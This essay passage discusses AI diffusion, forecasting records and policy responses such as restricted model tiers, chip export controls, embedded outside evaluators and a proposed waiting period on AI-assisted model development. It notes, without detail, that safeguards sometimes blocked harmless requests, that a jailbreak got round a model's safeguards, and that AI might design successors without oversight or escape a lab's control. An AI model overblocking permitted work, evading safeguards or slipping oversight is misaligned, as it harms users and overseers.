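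Other evidence fits either view. Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but just 6% see results, and attributes the gap to how companies are organized. Patel would expect similar numbers if the models weren't good enough. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that in November 2026 economists told Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, that firms, not technology, set the pace of adoption. The economists agree with Narayanan and Kapoor, but their description of AI use as "wide but shallow" would also fit Patel's view.

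Patel also argues from revenue. He wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off," or about 10,000 times too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, which is between 100 and 1,000 times less than tens of trillions. Revenue has grown fast, but Patel's figure was probably also rough. He expected hundreds of billions by 2030, which now looks too slow. But revenue would rise quickly whether models were getting better or firms were getting used to them, so its growth doesn't show which is happening.

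According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents arguably meet that standard for programming. Whether they meet it for other everyday tasks depends on how strictly one reads "general."

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will. But they also see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by frontier AI agents. This weakness on open-ended tasks is a missing capability, similar to the one Patel complains about. The two sides now seem closer than the terms "normal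 technology" and "cope" suggest.

Slow effects so far don't prove that later ones will be slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. The strongest test of Patel's explanation would be a licensed profession in which AI clearly does the work well. If AI still spreads slowly there after several years, the explanation fails.

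### How well do insiders forecast?

People at frontier labs see new models before anyone else, so they might be better at predicting what comes next. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

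| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
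| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecasts for both benchmarks were still far off. The researchers' forecast for mathematics was off by much more, even though they had all published at top AI conferences, so knowing the field evidently wasn't enough to forecast its progress accurately.

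The company leaders may have been both well informed and lucky. AI progress had sped up after 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. It did, so people who are usually optimistic forecast well. Leaders who are raising money are optimistic in slow years too. Their error is also small only because six months is a short time. If the one to five years that Shumer cites were stretched by the same factor of up to three, the range would be one to 15 years.

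Most of the table is about what the best models can do or what the labs earn. Only the last row is directly about diffusion, and the forecasts there were modestly too low. Most of the forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also did better on the technology than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. Although the technology advanced more slowly than predicted, the spread of AI, measured by revenue, ran ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion.

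Kokotajlo's earlier record gives less reason for confidence in forecasts of what everyone else will do. Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate," but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the second point in a podcast discussion with one of them.

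## What does the line imply for policy?

Governments can change how a technology spreads as well as forecast it, and politicians were quoting Gibson's line long before the AI boom. Jon Gerrard, Canada's secretary of state for science, research and development, used it in a January 1997 keynote speech in which he named access as a key issue, according to *Newsbytes*. A participant in Moloney and Henry's Usenet discussion found the *Newsbytes* report. Elon University records that Gibson had also spoken about access in 1993, when he told an education meeting that its plans might give most Americans "something like a level socio-economic playing field."

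Gerrard's wording, that the future "hasn't been evenly distributed yet," suits a minister because it suggests that somebody still has to do the distributing.

A government can't decide what to do from the line alone, because the right policy depends on why the distribution is uneven. People who lack the technology may simply be getting it later than others, or they may never catch up without help. They may not know that it exists, or a company or government may be keeping it from them on purpose. A policy that suits one of these cases can be useless or harmful in another.

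### Speeding up adoption

If people are only late to AI, a government can shorten their wait by paying for training and internet access, and by using AI in its own offices. A March 2026 briefing guide from Brookings, a Washington think tank, summarizes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's case that doing so is in a government's own interest.

Ding contrasts two routes to national economic power. A country can dominate innovation in a fast-growing new industry, or it can spread a general-purpose technology, one that almost every industry can use, through its whole economy. Ding thinks the second route matters more. Such technologies raise productivity slowly, after firms have retrained people and reorganized work, so a country gains little from an invention that its firms can't use. On this view, a country needs many people who can adapt AI to a factory or an insurance office, not just a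 few who can train a frontier model, and it could gain an economic lead even if it missed the original breakthrough.

If Ding is right, the United States should worry about ranking only 21st in AI use, even though it leads in building models. The main reason to doubt that his argument carries over to AI is that labs now use AI to speed up AI research. Steam engines and electric motors did much less to help their makers design better ones. So a country that leads in inventing AI might pull ahead faster than others can catch up by using it.

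Evidence that government programs speed up adoption is thin. Brookings points to Singapore, where programs aim to let small and medium-sized firms buy AI off the shelf. The share of these firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. But in its own report, Singapore attributes the rise mostly to the arrival of accessible generative AI tools, which were also available to firms in many other countries. Without a similar country that had the tools but no such programs, nobody can say how much the programs added.

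A government can also raise the adoption rate without changing much. Brookings cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which around 70% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and about 90% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Many small firms in the United States and Britain say that AI is "not applicable" to their business. Some may be right, but others probably haven't found a worthwhile use, and a demonstration by a similar firm might help them more than a subsidy would.

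### When waiting isn't enough

In KMWorld's *The future is a gimmick*, David Weinberger gives a snarkier version of the line, saying the future "just got distributed to the wealthy first." This adds wealth as a cause, which Gibson's version leaves out, but "first" still implies that everyone else will get the future later. Early figures can't distinguish those who will catch up from those who never will, so a government that waits to find out may lose years it could have used to deal with the obstacles.

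AI is unevenly distributed across languages. Brookings reports that in 2025, English accounted for 88% of the language-tagged models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korean speakers got much better service as models improved, but Korea is a rich market. Companies have less reason to improve their models in a language whose speakers can't pay much, so public money for training data could make more difference there than in Korea.

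Even if everyone uses AI, most of the gains could go to a few suppliers. Competition regulators have warned that a small number of companies may control the computing power, cloud services and data that AI depends on, and customers often find it expensive to switch. Governments have some leverage because they buy so much, often more than a tenth of GDP. Under US federal guidance from April 2025, agencies should look for data portability and compatible systems so that they don't depend on a single vendor.

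The gains may also be uneven among workers. In one study that Brookings cites, an AI tool raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15% on average, and novices gained much more than top performers. That should narrow the gap between the people who have these jobs. But payroll data show employment falling for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to more experienced colleagues. Both could be true, since a firm whose novices work faster may hire fewer of them. AI may also have little to do with the fall, since hiring in these occupations began to slow in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

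Brookings suggests spreading the ownership of productive assets, for example through public funds that pay dividends to citizens, if AI eventually replaces far more labor than it does now. Citizens could benefit from such a fund without ever using AI. Anyone who starts from Gibson's line could easily miss this, because the line is about who has the technology, not who gets the money.

### Keeping access uneven on purpose

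Sometimes a company or a government doesn't want an even distribution. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations it approves for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

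Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains how these safeguards worked in the versions released in June. When a Fable user asked about certain topics, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests. Most users therefore lost very little, but a security researcher without approval could lose the very ability they wanted.

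The safety case for giving defenders a model first is that a model that can find software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Early access lets defenders fix some flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them. The head start can be short. Anthropic went from giving only a handful of organizations access to releasing a public version in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

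The safeguards can also fail. Soon after Fable 5 came out on June 9, a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards) prompted the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were available again by July 1, and a new filter in Fable blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure doesn't show how well the filter would block a new technique.

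Critics of restricted access can object that it entrenches the few who already have power. Anthropic decides who qualifies for Mythos, and a large bank can probably get through an application more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software the bank relies on. This is a good reason to have someone other than the seller set the criteria and to help small defenders apply, but a weaker reason to give everyone the unrestricted model, since attackers would get it too.

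The US government restricts computing power too. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these overseas chips.

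Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the security argument for export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so the policy he thinks is safer is also good for his business. That doesn't make him wrong, but export controls would also hurt people outside China. Chinese labs publish many of the best free, downloadable models, and firms in poor countries that rely on them would have to wait longer for better ones.

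### Seeing what the labs have

The public can't debate who should have a model if it doesn't know the model exists. The simplest remedy is to make labs disclose what they have. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a lab can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

In October 2026 Anthropic instead gave employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have company equipment, desks and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance and decides what falls within them. These categories include customer data and details of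 model architecture, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The limits mattered in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers." That is a good reason for secrecy if AI is advancing too fast. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

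Even so, the public learned more about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company had said publicly that the speed-up was considerable, but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could easily have pictured a much smaller speed-up.

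Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners are backed by a government, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. Amodei wants a law requiring this kind of access at all frontier labs.

#### Making the labs wait

Outside evaluators can report on an internal model, but their reports don't stop a lab from using it to build a stronger one. In his November essay, Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. He wants to prevent AI systems from repeatedly designing their own successors without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

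Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, estimated the effect of these steps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He projects that a 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

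These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the proposal would gain months, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He estimates that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead while giving everyone else very little extra time.

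David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this charge before. The charge doesn't fit the waiting period very well, because a wait for much stronger models would mostly hold back whichever lab is ahead. It is more plausible for the audits and risk assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new competitor.

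The waiting period could also reverse the order usually implied by Gibson's line, with customers using a new model for their work before the lab's own researchers can use it for theirs. It would limit what the lab does with the model but wouldn't by itself stop the lab from selling it.

### Does "already here" leave anything to decide?

Calling the future "already here" can suggest that it is too late to decide whether to have a technology and that politics can only determine who gets it and when, an assumption that suits anyone selling the technology.

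Gibson's line is roughly true of a model that millions of people already use, but not of models that nobody has built. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is "infeasible and undesirable," but he also argues that the risk of disaster isn't fixed and depends on what developers and societies choose to do. Both think people can still influence the arrival of more powerful AI, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of that influence.

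Some technologies also never arrive. Weinberger points out that before the Wright brothers, somebody could have said that flying machines with flapping wings were already here and just unevenly distributed, because only their inventors had them, even though the machines didn't work.

Gibson counted electric light as the future wherever people still lacked it. On his reading, the whole question is who gets a technology, including whether anyone does, because there is no single moment when it has arrived and only needs to be shared out. Decisions about distribution also affect what people invent next. The chip rule influences how soon Moonshot can train its next model, and Amodei's waiting period would determine when a lab could use one model to help build another.

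But fairer access works better as an answer for AI's benefits than for its dangers. If somebody uses AI to make a biological weapon, or a lab loses control of a model, people who have never used AI could die too. Fairer access wouldn't protect them, so they have a stake in whether anyone builds the model at all.
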